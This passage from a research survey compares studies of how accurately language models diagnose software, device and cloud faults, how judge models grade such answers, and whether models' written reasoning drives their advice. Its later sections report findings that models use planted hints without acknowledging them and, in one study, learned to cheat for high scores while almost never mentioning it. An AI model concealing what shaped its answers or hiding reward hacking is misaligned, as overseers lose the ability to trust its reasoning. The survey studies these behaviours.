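Roughly 26% to 43% of answers were partially correct, depending on the model and the set of projects. In the best result on recent projects, 16.49% of answers were correct, 30.41% were partially correct and 53.09% were incorrect. The success rate is therefore 16%, or 47% if partially correct answers count, and Kim, Garg and colleagues report both figures. A partially correct answer could be anything from a good fix with a wrong aside to a list of correct steps that leaves out an essential one.

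The benchmark also gives a rough idea of what people need help with. A model classified the problems behind the sample of answers that human graders checked. It attributed 28.8% to faulty logic, 28.5% to environment and configuration, and 14.6% to dependencies. Only 1.9% were syntax problems, even though that category included type errors and failed compilation. Based on these figures, a syntax mistake is a poor first guess. But the questions were put to project maintainers, and people who can find their own syntax errors have no reason to ask a maintainer, so the figures may understate how common these errors are.

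### Old questions and new ones

Comparisons between studies are unreliable, but each of these three also compared older and newer material by a single standard and found the newer material harder.

| Comparison | Older or all material | Newer material |
|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues: free ChatGPT, answers without any error | 53% | 42% |
| Shah and colleagues: o1-preview, acceptable answers | 95.5% | 83.0% |
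| Shah and colleagues: Llama 3.1 405B, acceptable answers | 76.5% | 47.9% |
| Kim, Garg and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 3.7 in thinking mode, fully correct answers about JavaScript projects | 44% | 15.4% |

Kabir and colleagues split their questions into those from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Shah and colleagues built a second test, StackUnseen, from questions asked between September 2023 and May 2024. Weaker models' scores generally fell more on this test than stronger models' did, so the ranking stayed much the same while the gaps widened.

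A model might do worse on new questions because it doesn't know the latest versions of the software. Alternatively, its scores on the old questions might be inflated because it had seen the published solutions. Either would produce the pattern in the table, but only the first is a problem for someone using a new version.

To investigate the gap in their own results, Kim, Garg and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 rebuild 50 problems from recent projects, each inside a new, artificial project. The bug and the satisfaction conditions stayed the same, but the new project used only languages and libraries old enough for the tested model to know. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 74% of the rebuilt problems correctly, 16% partially correctly and 10% incorrectly. On the real recent projects, it answered 11.34% correctly.

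They conclude that outdated knowledge is the main cause of the low scores, and that the model reasons well when it knows the software. The first claim is plausible, but the experiment changed more than the age of the libraries. The artificial projects were about 60% as large as the real ones and much better documented, and a model from the same family had written them. The agent also kept working until the problem was reproducible within the project's own files, which may have made faults that originally depended on something outside those files easier to find. The 74% shows that the model could handle many of these problems under favourable conditions, but the experiment did not measure how much each condition contributed.

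### Thorough answers, wrong fault

*Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, June 2026) tested the newest models in this group of studies. It used 991 questions from Reddit, with 350 about data recovery, 335 about phones and 306 about computers. Repair technicians with over ten years' experience wrote a reference solution for each question, and a second group checked the solutions. Three of the six models were proprietary (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4), and three were open models that anyone can download (DeepSeek 3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 3.6).

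A judge model scored each answer on four criteria. It rated *correctness* (technical accuracy compared with the technician's solution), *completeness* (whether the answer has enough steps and detail) and *practicality* (whether a non-expert could follow it) from 1 to 5. It scored *safety* as 1 if the advice was unlikely to cause damage or injury, and 0 otherwise.

GPT-5.4 did best overall. On computer repair in English, it averaged 4.56 for completeness but 3.37 for correctness. On the correctness scale, 3 means partially accurate with important technical points missing, and 4 means accurate apart from small gaps. The typical answer looked nearly complete but was between partly and mostly right. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the judge saw the technician's solution only when scoring correctness. But users don't have that solution either, so the completeness score may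 be closer to how the answer looks to them.

Rahman and colleagues read GPT-5.4's low-scoring answers to see what had gone wrong. In computer repair, the model conflated distinct kinds of failure and did not prioritize the physical clues that would have distinguished them. It also tended to produce long checklists full of commands without identifying the most useful next step. In data recovery, it sometimes recommended software tools before considering that the drive might be physically damaged, or suggested a disk-repair utility before the user had copied the drive. Running such a utility on a failing drive before copying it can destroy the data the user wants back.

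In phone repair, GPT-5.4 had trouble with circuit board faults and often left out the electrical tests that would locate them. These findings are about its worst answers, and Rahman and colleagues do not say how common each error was.

The other models scored lower, sometimes much lower. On phone repair, the judge rated fewer than a quarter of the answers from Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 as safe. When Rahman and colleagues translated the questions into Bangla, GPT-5.4's correctness score for computer repair fell from 3.37 to 2.85, although its completeness score barely changed.

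Only 17 of the 306 computer questions concerned the operating system or other software, so most of the benchmark is unlike diagnosing a problem from a pasted error message. The test also made diagnosis harder than it needs to be, because the prompt asked for one concise paragraph, included the instruction "Work with the information given", and allowed only a single reply. Questioning the user improved the diagnoses in Marozzo and Liò's experiment, so an assistant might do better in a real conversation than it did on this benchmark.

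One number from this benchmark is especially easy to misread. Rahman and colleagues combine the four criteria into an overall score,

$$\text{overall} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{\text{correctness}}{5} + \frac{\text{completeness}}{5} + \frac{\text{practicality}}{5} + \text{safety}\right)$$

GPT-5.4's best result was 0.84, for data recovery in English. This does not mean that 84% of its answers were right, because a wrong diagnosis directly lowers only one of the score's four terms. The three scales also start at 1, so an answer with the worst possible mark on every criterion would still get 0.15.

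### Errors by the grader

Kabir and colleagues labelled answers by hand, but most of the other results rely on a language model as judge, which can also be wrong. Shah and colleagues compared several such judges with human experts on answers to 136 questions. The best judge agreed with the experts on whether an answer was acceptable in 84.4% of cases, and it needed to see the accepted human answer to reach that rate.

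That is an error rate of 15.6%, more than three times the 4.5% of answers that o1-preview supposedly got wrong. To see what this could do to the result, let $p$ be the true share of acceptable answers, $s$ the probability that the judge accepts a good answer and $f$ the probability that it accepts a bad one. The acceptance rate the judge reports is

$$a = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

If the judge made mistakes equally often in both directions, $s$ would be 0.844 and $f$ would be 0.156, and the reported rate could never exceed 84.4%, even for a perfect model. o1-preview got 95.5%, so those values can't hold for its answers. The judge may have been more accurate on them than on the older models' answers used to test it, or its mistakes may have been mostly accepting bad answers. If, for illustration, it accepted every good answer and half of the bad ones, the true failure rate would be 9%, twice the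 reported 4.5%.

The judge's task was harder in Kim, Garg and colleagues' benchmark because the conversations were long and there were three possible verdicts. Two experienced engineers graded 310 answers for comparison and gave the same verdict on 75% of them. The judge's verdict matched one engineer's 66% of the time and the other's 56%. Kim, Garg and colleagues report an average agreement of 65.92%, but that includes the easier question of whether an answer was too long.

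The lists of satisfaction conditions also have gaps. Human reviewers considered 86.3% of the conditions accurate but only 65.7% of the lists complete. A missing condition should usually help models, because the judge cannot fail an answer for not meeting a requirement that isn't on the list, though Kim, Garg and colleagues worry that incomplete lists penalise models unfairly. An inaccurate condition, however, can cause a good answer to fail.

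Kim, Garg and colleagues also ran three successive versions of Anthropic's Sonnet on 149 issues that the human graders had checked. Sonnet 3.7 gave 12 fully correct answers, and Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 gave 18 each. They take the similar counts as evidence that the judge is stable. The counts could also be similar because the newer models are no better at this task, or because the judge cannot tell a better answer from a worse one.

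Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested the 2024 models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Stack Overflow questions and had each model grade both sets of answers. Each gave the other's answers a higher average score than its own. GPT-4o gave Claude's answers 7.21 and its own 7.08, while Claude gave GPT-4o's answers 6.77 and its own 5.88. The two judges' averages for the same Claude answers differed by 1.33 points, about five times the overall difference between the models.

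People usually worry about the opposite bias, that a judge will favour its own answers. This concern applies to the study by Rahman and colleagues, because the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, was from the same family as the top scorer, GPT-5.4. They did not check the judge against human graders. Shah and colleagues found no significant self-preference in six judges when they could see a reference answer, and only marginal signs of it in two of the six when they could not. This is mildly reassuring about the correctness scores, but less so about the other three criteria, for which the judge had no reference. However, Shah and colleagues studied older models and programming questions.

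Grading against a reference answer is also difficult because a fault often has more than one good fix. Kabir and colleagues found that 83% of ChatGPT's debugging answers differed from the accepted human answer in some way, but only 55% contained an error. A judge that relied too heavily on the reference would have marked many correct answers wrong.

### The figures side by side

| Study | Questions | Models | Grader | What counts against an answer | Result |
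|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | 517 from Stack Overflow | Free ChatGPT of 2023 | Researchers | Any error | 52% of answers |
| Shah and colleagues | 925 older forum questions, plus a newer set | Models up to 2024 | Language model with a reference answer | User would have to keep searching | Best model: 4.5% on older questions, 17.0% on newer |
| Kim, Garg and colleagues | GitHub issues from recent projects | Six models, up to early 2025 | Language model with satisfaction conditions | Anything short of fully correct | 83.5% to 92.8% of answers |
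| Mohammed and colleagues | 15 about existing code | 20 models, including GPT-5 | Detailed marking schemes | Any false statement | 58.3% of responses, averaged over models |
| Rahman and colleagues | 991 about device repair | Six models, including GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Points lost on each criterion | Best model, computer repair: correctness 3.37 out of 5 |

The main difference between the table's rows is the task, so the table does not show that assistants became very reliable by 2024 and then much worse. Shah and colleagues asked self-contained questions that a forum had already solved, while Kim, Garg and colleagues asked about unfamiliar projects and required every condition to be met. Measuring a real trend would require asking several generations of models the same questions and grading the answers in the same way. Among these studies, the small Sonnet comparison comes closest to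 that, but it is hard to interpret.

Averaging the rows also doesn't give the error rate that an ordinary user faces. People tend to post on a forum after the obvious fixes have failed, so everyday questions to an assistant may be easier than forum questions. But researchers discard posts that nobody solved, or that depend on a photograph or a link, and those may be among the hardest to diagnose. The net effect of these two biases is unknown.

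The figures are not misdiagnosis rates either. An answer can fail because of a mistyped function name even though its diagnosis is correct, or pass because its fix happened to work despite a wrong diagnosis.

Newer models have since replaced the most recent ones in the table and would probably score higher on the same questions. The size of the improvement may depend on how much information they are given. Claude Opus 4.7 found every root cause in *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence*, but it had notes about the machines involved. The people asking for help in these studies usually supplied far less information.

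## Can an evaluation tell a right diagnosis from a lucky fix?

To count misdiagnoses, a grader has to score the cause an answer names separately from the fix it recommends. Most of the common ways to grade a troubleshooting answer don't do this.

| Method | What the grader checks | What the grader can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running the fix | Whether the symptom goes away | A wrong diagnosis whose fix works anyway |
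| Matching a reference answer | Whether the answer agrees with a known solution | A good answer that differs from the reference |
| Scoring against a rubric | Whether the answer meets written criteria | Whether the fix works, and anything the criteria leave out |
| Asking for a preference | Which answer people like better | Errors that people don't notice |
| Grading the reasoning | Whether the evidence and the steps support the diagnosis | Reasoning that the model didn't write down |

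### Four answers to one error message

Suppose four assistants answer the deploy.sh question, where the true cause is a disk mounted with the noexec option. The first names noexec and tells the user to move the script to a disk that allows execution, which works. The second also names noexec but recommends only `chmod +x`, which doesn't solve the problem. The third blames Windows line endings and tells the user to convert the file and start it with `bash deploy.sh`. The file has no Windows line endings, but the script runs anyway. The fourth gives the original answer about a quoting mistake on line 12.

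In an execution test, the grader follows each answer's instructions and scores it 1 if the script runs and 0 if it doesn't. The last column below uses the troubleshooting rubric from *FactoryBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models diagnose faults in industrial robot arms from sensor readings. Under this rubric, an answer gets 1 for the right root cause with a plausible corrective step, 0.5 for the right cause without one, and 0 for a wrong cause.

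| Diagnosis | Fix | Execution test | FactoryBench's rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| noexec | Move the script to a disk that allows execution | 1 | 1 |
| noexec | `chmod +x deploy.sh` | 0 | 0.5 |
| Windows line endings | Convert the file and run `bash deploy.sh` | 1 | 0 |
| Quoting mistake | Correct line 12 and run `chmod +x deploy.sh` | 0 | 0 |
| *Average* | | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The execution test and the rubric rank the middle two answers in opposite orders. The line-endings answer ties for first in the execution test and for last under the rubric. Which ranking is better depends on the user. Someone who has to get the website online tonight is better off with `bash deploy.sh`, but whoever maintains the nightly job is better off knowing about noexec, even if the command that comes with it is useless, because they can look up the remedy.

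The rubric's scores also depend on how the judge interprets "plausible". Nobody runs the fix, and `chmod +x` is the usual remedy for this message, so a careless judge could give the second answer full marks. The rubric's average would then be 0.5, the same as the execution test's, although the two methods would disagree on half of the answers.

A stricter execution test would start the script directly, as the nightly job does, and the line-endings answer would fail. But suppose a fifth assistant wrongly claimed that the file was damaged and told the user to save a fresh copy on another disk. If that disk allows execution, the answer passes even the stricter test. A stricter test catches more wrong diagnoses, but it still misses any whose fix passes the test.

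### When the fix works and the diagnosis is wrong

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the two scores can differ, using a biology task that resembles troubleshooting. The researchers simulated networks of 20 invented genes that control three visible traits, and put one hidden fault in each network, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block genes and observe the effects. It then had to name the faulty part and how it had failed before proposing a change to restore the healthy traits.

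Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each restored all 20 networks of medium difficulty, but Opus diagnosed only 55% of them correctly and Sonnet 35%. An execution test alone would have given both models a perfect score. A fix could work despite a wrong diagnosis because changing a gene further down the chain can compensate for the fault, much as `bash deploy.sh` gets around the mount option. All seven models in the study restored more networks than they diagnosed, though for the weakest ones the difference was within the margin of error. These percentages don't carry over to computer problems, because those may have more or fewer workarounds.

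Because Gogleva and colleagues had built the networks, they could also check whether an agent could have identified the correct fault. In 7 of 60 networks, another fault would have produced the same results in every experiment available to the agent. A grader with one reference answer would mark that other fault wrong, even though no agent could have ruled it out. Researchers can run this check on few troubleshooting benchmarks, since it requires simulating every possible fault.

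But missing evidence explains little of the gap. When an experiment could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, yet only 30% of those sessions ended in a correct diagnosis. In one session, three experiments in a row contradicted the theory that a gene called G008 was at fault. Fourteen experiments later, the agent blamed G008 anyway, and its fix worked.

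To find out what had gone wrong, Gogleva and colleagues gave models complete records of earlier sessions. The models picked the right cause 88% to 100% of the time when the record included the predicted result of every experiment under each of two rival causes, but only 51% to 74% of the time when they had to work out those predictions themselves. In terms of Bayes' rule, they misjudged how likely the evidence would be under each cause, as did the assistant that blamed a quoting mistake for "Permission denied".

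### Checking against a known solution

A reference answer lets a grader score the diagnosis directly if the comparison is good enough. *Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for Technical Telecom Question Answering* (2025) compares answers with references by shared wording, by similarity of meaning, and with a judge model. Shared wording is the weakest of these for a diagnosis, because contradictory statements such as "The disk has noexec set" and "The disk does not have noexec set" can share most of their words.

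*TechSupportEval* (2025), from the NetManAIOps research group, tries to make the comparison more exact. It turns the key facts of the reference into a fill-in-the-blank test, which a language model completes using the answer. For deploy.sh, the sentence might be "The disk carries the option ____". The line-endings answer contains nothing to fill that blank. A second part shuffles the steps of the reference solution and has the model put them back in order using the answer, to check that the answer has every step in the right sequence.

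To test the method, five experts marked the accuracy of answers from three systems to 282 technical support questions. TechSupportEval reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning it would score a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one about 91% of the time. This is a good result, but a correct answer whose fix differs from the reference would presumably lose marks for its steps.

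The result also depends on how closely the grader requires a diagnosis to match the actual fault. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, tested agents on 754 faults in two online systems, a shop and a train-ticket service. On the shop, GPT-5 named the faulty component in 86% of cases, but named both the component and the type of fault in only 68%. Telling the deploy.sh user that "something is wrong with the disk" would meet the first standard but not the second, and would give the user very little to act on.

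### Helpful, detailed and wrong

A grader can learn something from preferences about whether people can use an answer, but preferences are a poor measure of diagnosis. In the study by Kabir and colleagues, most of the ChatGPT answers that programmers preferred were wrong. A user who had tried the four deploy.sh answers would have good reason to prefer the line-endings answer to the one that named noexec and recommended `chmod +x`.

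Combined scores have a similar weakness. *Never Come Up Empty* (2025), a study of answers to software developers' questions, used GPT-4o to give each answer a single score from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, technical correctness and level of detail. When the researchers compared these scores with human ratings, they counted a 6 or higher as good. Suppose a judge scored the line-endings answer by averaging 9 for helpfulness, 2 for correctness and 8 for detail. The answer would get 6.3 and count as good despite the misdiagnosis. Rahman and colleagues' overall score would give 0.80 to repair advice with the lowest mark for correctness and full marks for everything else.

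FactoryBench gives no credit for style or detail, but its averages don't separate full marks from half marks. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.189 on 143 troubleshooting questions. It got full marks on 14.0% of them, half marks on 9.8% and nothing on 76.2%, so it made the right diagnosis in 23.8%. On a second set of 143 questions, which asked for the one wrong setting on a robot, it averaged higher, at 0.241, but got full marks on only one question and half marks on 67.

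GPT-5.1 had typically listed 8 to 12 generic suggestions that included the right setting. Some of these lists got half marks, even though the judges were supposed to give 0 to a generic list that did not single out the right setting. The equivalent for deploy.sh would be a list of ten possible causes of "Permission denied" that includes noexec. A user could work through the list, but the assistant would hardly have diagnosed the problem.

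Reporting the scores separately avoids most of this. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) gives separate scores for accuracy, actionability and persuasiveness to online advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. It also shows that separate scores can be hard to compare. The researchers scored every chatbot reply, but scored web pages and Reddit comments only if they were relevant to the question. An irrelevant reply therefore counted against a chatbot, while an irrelevant web page had no effect on the accuracy figure.

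### How far to trust a judge model

Most of these schemes rely on a language model to do the marking. Studies usually report how often it agrees with people, but raw agreement can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. If two graders each reject 90% of answers at random, they will still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

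Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, an observed agreement of 91% would give a kappa of only 0.5.

Judges do best on narrow questions. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), the judge decided whether a reported security flaw matched the known evidence, and it agreed with two human experts on 48 of 50 findings. *SLR-Eval* (2026) breaks the grading of software specifications into many small criteria. A single judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of them, about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other (89.6%). "Does the answer name noexec as the cause?" is similarly narrow, so a judge could probably count misdiagnoses well if the true causes were already known.

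Broader questions give more mixed results. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that judges' agreement with human scores ranged from "near-human to unusable", depending on the software task. *Never Come Up Empty* reports only moderate agreement for its combined score. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) tested 26 models as judges of code and found them much less accurate than they were on earlier tests of judging.

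A judge can also rank systems well while making many mistakes about individual answers, because the mistakes partly cancel out when scores are averaged. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), scores from a panel of three judge models correlated at 0.972 with those from three human experts, and the two panels agreed on 88.2% of comparisons between systems. These results are good evidence that such a panel can help someone choose an assistant, but weaker evidence that it can tell whether a particular diagnosis is right.

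Agreement among judges is even weaker evidence. FactoryBench takes the median verdict of three models, which were unanimous on 87.5% of 6,617 answers. Most answers scored 0, so chance accounts for much of this agreement. A version of kappa for three graders, which corrects for chance, is 0.60. The benchmark also tested all three judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites earlier research in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores but agreed only weakly with people.

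Superficial cues can change a verdict too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) showed judges pairs of code samples, one of them known to be better, and added cues to the prompt that were irrelevant to quality, such as appeals to authority or remarks about length. Judges became more accurate when the cues favored the better sample and less accurate when the cues favored the worse one. In the largest shift for a GPT-based judge, distracting material reduced its accuracy at choosing between software tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. The paper also cites work in which judges were swayed by redundant code that didn't change what a program did. Rahman and colleagues told their judge to ignore grammar and style when scoring correctness, but without a human check it is hard to know how well the judge followed that instruction.

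The most worrying bias for misdiagnosis is a tendency to approve answers. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that judges are often better at recognising correct answers than incorrect ones. Having the judge answer the question first and use that answer as a reference helped it catch errors when its own answer was right, but made its verdicts worse when its answer was wrong. A judge that would have attributed the deploy.sh problem to a missing execute permission could therefore mark down the only assistant that diagnosed it correctly.

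A reference written by an expert should prevent this, but *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. The references in that experiment were deliberately false, so ignoring them was in a sense sensible. In troubleshooting, however, a true cause can also look wrong to a judge, and assistants are most likely to misdiagnose those cases.

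### Grading the investigation

Grading a model's reasoning can show whether a correct answer follows from the evidence or is right by luck. The largest such study in this report is *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, by Evelien Riddell and colleagues at the University of Waterloo. They tested six open models on 48,000 simulated cloud failures, sometimes in a single pass and sometimes as agents that could look up information. The model had to give three ranked hypotheses in each run. The best model's hypotheses included the right component and type of fault in 36% of cases on the easier of two systems and 9% on the harder one.

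Riddell and colleagues then had GPT-5 look for 16 kinds of reasoning failure in 3,073 of the runs. The failures fall into three groups:

- General failures include inventing evidence, relying on evidence too weak for the claim, and *anchoring*, which means settling on one hypothesis too early.
- Failures specific to diagnosis include misreading a measurement, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and blaming the component that reported a symptom.
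- Procedural failures include keeping a belief after later evidence has contradicted it, and repeating steps without making progress.

*LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, the University of Waterloo's summary of the study, lists invented evidence and insufficient evidence as the most common kinds of failure. The average run contained about five kinds.

A correct diagnosis was at least 15 percentage points less likely when the reasoning showed any of four failures: anchoring, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence, or failure to revise a belief. This is a correlation, and difficult cases may well cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answers.

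Two flaws, insufficient evidence and blaming the reporting component, were unexpectedly associated with higher accuracy. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their scoring. They counted a run as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right, and as flawed if any of them contained the flaw. A model with one good hypothesis still had to supply two more, which were often weak. These figures therefore can't show how many right diagnoses rested on bad reasoning, because the flaw and the right answer may belong to different hypotheses.

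The labels seem fairly reliable, with a kappa of 0.92, but that figure comes from two of the researchers reviewing 30 runs that GPT-5 had already labelled. Thirty runs contain few examples of the rarer failures, and reviewers can more easily agree with a label if they see it before judging the run themselves.

*Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kim, Park and colleagues, presents a similar analysis of 1,675 runs by five models. A Claude agent answered yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the model had mistaken a symptom for the root cause. The models misinterpreted data in 71.2% of runs, left relevant components or measurements unexamined in 63.9%, and mistook a symptom for the cause in 39.9%. The share of completely correct answers ranged from 3.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 12.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

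A common failure does not necessarily decide the outcome. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model but left more unexamined than three of the other four. Kim, Park and colleagues blame the agent software that all five models shared, because the main failures were frequent in every model. They may be right, but they tested only one such framework, and the models could also share weaknesses. Adding warnings about these failures to Claude Sonnet 4's prompt did not help much. The model acknowledged the warnings in its written reasoning but still misread the data.

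The best measurement of right answers on thin evidence comes from Cloud-OpsBench. For each fault, Wang and colleagues listed the facts an investigator would need to establish, allowing for alternative routes. In one case, a currency service received no traffic because it was set to look for programs with two labels and the programs had only one of them. An agent had to find that the service had no working destinations ($M_1$), then either read both settings in a single configuration file ($M_4$) or look up the required labels ($M_2$) and the actual labels ($M_3$) separately:

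$$M_1 \wedge [M_4 \vee (M_2 \wedge M_3)]$$

An agent that established $M_1$ and $M_2$ and then gave the right diagnosis without checking the actual labels would get full marks for its answer, even though its evidence was incomplete.

GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis on incomplete evidence in 33.1% of cases on the shop and 29.4% on the train-ticket service. Since it was right in 68% of cases on each, nearly half of its correct diagnoses lacked full support. It gathered complete evidence but gave a wrong diagnosis in only 3.9% of cases on the shop and 1.5% on the train-ticket service. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, showed the reverse pattern. On the shop, it gathered complete evidence but gave a wrong diagnosis in 21.7% of cases, and gave a correct diagnosis on incomplete evidence in 9.2%.

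A diagnosis can be well reasoned even when its evidence is incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked 100 correct but unsupported diagnoses from GPT-5 and two other models by hand. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to its source. Acting on the message alone can be reasonable, as when suggesting `chmod +x` for "Permission denied", but it leaves the faulty setting unconfirmed. In 22, the evidence still fitted several causes and the agent had in effect guessed. The remaining five had good evidence that was not on the list of required facts.

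*DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace faults in data systems, calls a correct answer without such support a "lucky guess" and cites similar findings about cloud failures and coding agents. An agent can also consider the right cause and still give a wrong answer. In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026), the model Qwen3.7-Plus had considered the true root cause in 84% to 95% of the runs in which it blamed the wrong component. A grader who saw only the answers would have missed this.

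Wang and colleagues graded agents on what they had looked up and deliberately ignored their stated reasoning. A chat assistant doesn't look anything up on the user's machine, so a grader would have only its stated reasoning.

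## Does the written reasoning determine the advice?

A chat assistant's written reasoning can explain its advice only if the advice depended on that reasoning. Suppose that before giving the deploy.sh answer, the assistant wrote in its thinking text roughly that the disk allows programs to run, so the fault must be in the script, and that line 12 has a quoting mistake. The assistant could have reached this misdiagnosis in two ways.

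The error may have been *reasoning-first*, meaning that the model wrote a false premise about the disk and reasoned from it to a quoting mistake on line 12. Or it may have been *answer-first*, meaning that the pasted script made that diagnosis likely from the start and the model wrote steps that led to it. The written reasoning would be the same in both cases, but correcting the premise would distinguish them. The diagnosis and the fix should change if the error was reasoning-first, whereas the model should still diagnose line 12 if it was answer-first.

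In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained tiny models only on arithmetic and found that they could learn either to rely on their written reasoning or to skip it. The numbers wrapped round to 0 after 96, and each sum included one intermediate step, as in 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. If someone changes that step to 20 − 19, a model that relies on it answers 1, while a model that skips it still answers 96. The models learned to rely on the step when it was nearly always right in their training examples. They learned to skip it once errors in it passed a certain frequency, and some went through a phase of doing both. Chat assistants are much larger and learn from much messier text, but the experiment shows that ordinary training can lead to either behaviour.

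### Necessity, sufficiency and completeness

Researchers usually call the written steps a *chain of thought*, or CoT. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat it as the middle step between the prompt $P$ and the answer $A$, and label it $C$. If the reasoning is faithful, everything in the prompt that matters to the answer should pass through $C$ rather than go directly from $P$ to $A$. They define three properties.

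*Necessity* means that changing the reasoning changes the answer. Establishing it requires altering the reasoning and checking the result, because reading the text alone can't show whether the answer depends on it.

*Sufficiency* means that the reasoning alone fixes the answer:

$$H(A \mid C) \text{ is low}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer once we know the reasoning. It is zero if only one answer is possible. Entropy remains high if the thinking text stops at "there may be a problem with permissions or with the script".

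*Completeness* means that the reasoning mentions everything in the prompt that mattered:

$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

The left side is the information the prompt still gives about the answer once we know the reasoning. Suppose the user had added "I think my quotes are off", and this remark led the model to line 12. If the reasoning never mentions the remark or its effect, someone who has both the prompt and the reasoning can predict the answer better than someone who has only the reasoning.

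Reasoning can have one of these properties without the others. For example, thinking text that ends "so line 12 is the cause" is sufficient, but the model might have blamed line 12 even if it had reasoned differently. None of the three properties requires the reasoning to be true, so a reasoning-first misdiagnosis could pass all the tests.

These properties are hard to measure. Jia, Benton and Easley compared two models on science questions with misleading hints. As classified by judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B did so in 54.3%. One measure of necessity, which compares a model's answers with and without access to its reasoning, ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher. They conclude that this measure is unreliable. But acknowledging a hint is closer to completeness than to necessity, and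 by their definitions a model can do well on one property and badly on the other.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Most of the evidence on completeness comes from planting a hint in a multiple-choice question and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues started this line of work in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the favoured letter, with accuracy dropping by as much as 36%, and that their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* treats this result as a rejection of the simplest picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the reasoning.

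In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short, paraphrased it or added mistakes to it. The effect on the model's answer varied a great deal from task to task.

These were not yet reasoning models. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues. Chen and colleagues' paper also describes training models in settings where they could cheat to get a high score. The models learned to cheat, but in most of these settings they almost never mentioned it.

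Those low rates do not hold for every model. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). They acknowledged hints that pointed to a previous answer least often, at 35.5%. The measured rates also depend on the classification method, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

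A second paper from March 2026, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compares the thinking text with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong option that the hint favoured.

| Where the model referred to the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The models differed widely in how often they mentioned the hint only in their thinking text. Qwen3.5-27B did so in 19.6% of cases and Step-3.5-Flash in 94.7%. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in its 819 answers, though its thinking text did 93.0% of the time. In such cases, users of a chat product that hides the thinking text see no mention of the hint.

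The 55.4% is a rough figure. Young searched for keywords, including common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in thousands of words of thinking text without referring to the hint. The count also includes any cases where the model would have chosen the same wrong option without the hint, and so had nothing to acknowledge.

Hint studies also leave most of the reasoning untested. A model that doesn't mention a hint, such as a professor's suggestion that the answer is A, may still have worked through every step it wrote.

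### Inserting a mistake

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, test individual steps in a model's reasoning. They take a question that the model has answered correctly in at least three steps, and alter one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. They then delete everything after that step and make the model continue from the altered text. They delete the later steps because a model that is shown its whole reasoning and asked again for an answer could work it out from the question.

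On arithmetic problems, Jia and Mu changed a number or swapped an operation, such as plus for minus. On other questions, they inserted a confident false claim, ruled out the correct option, reversed a conclusion, drew a misleading analogy or contradicted a fact. The model could then ignore the mistake and carry on with its original reasoning, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer.

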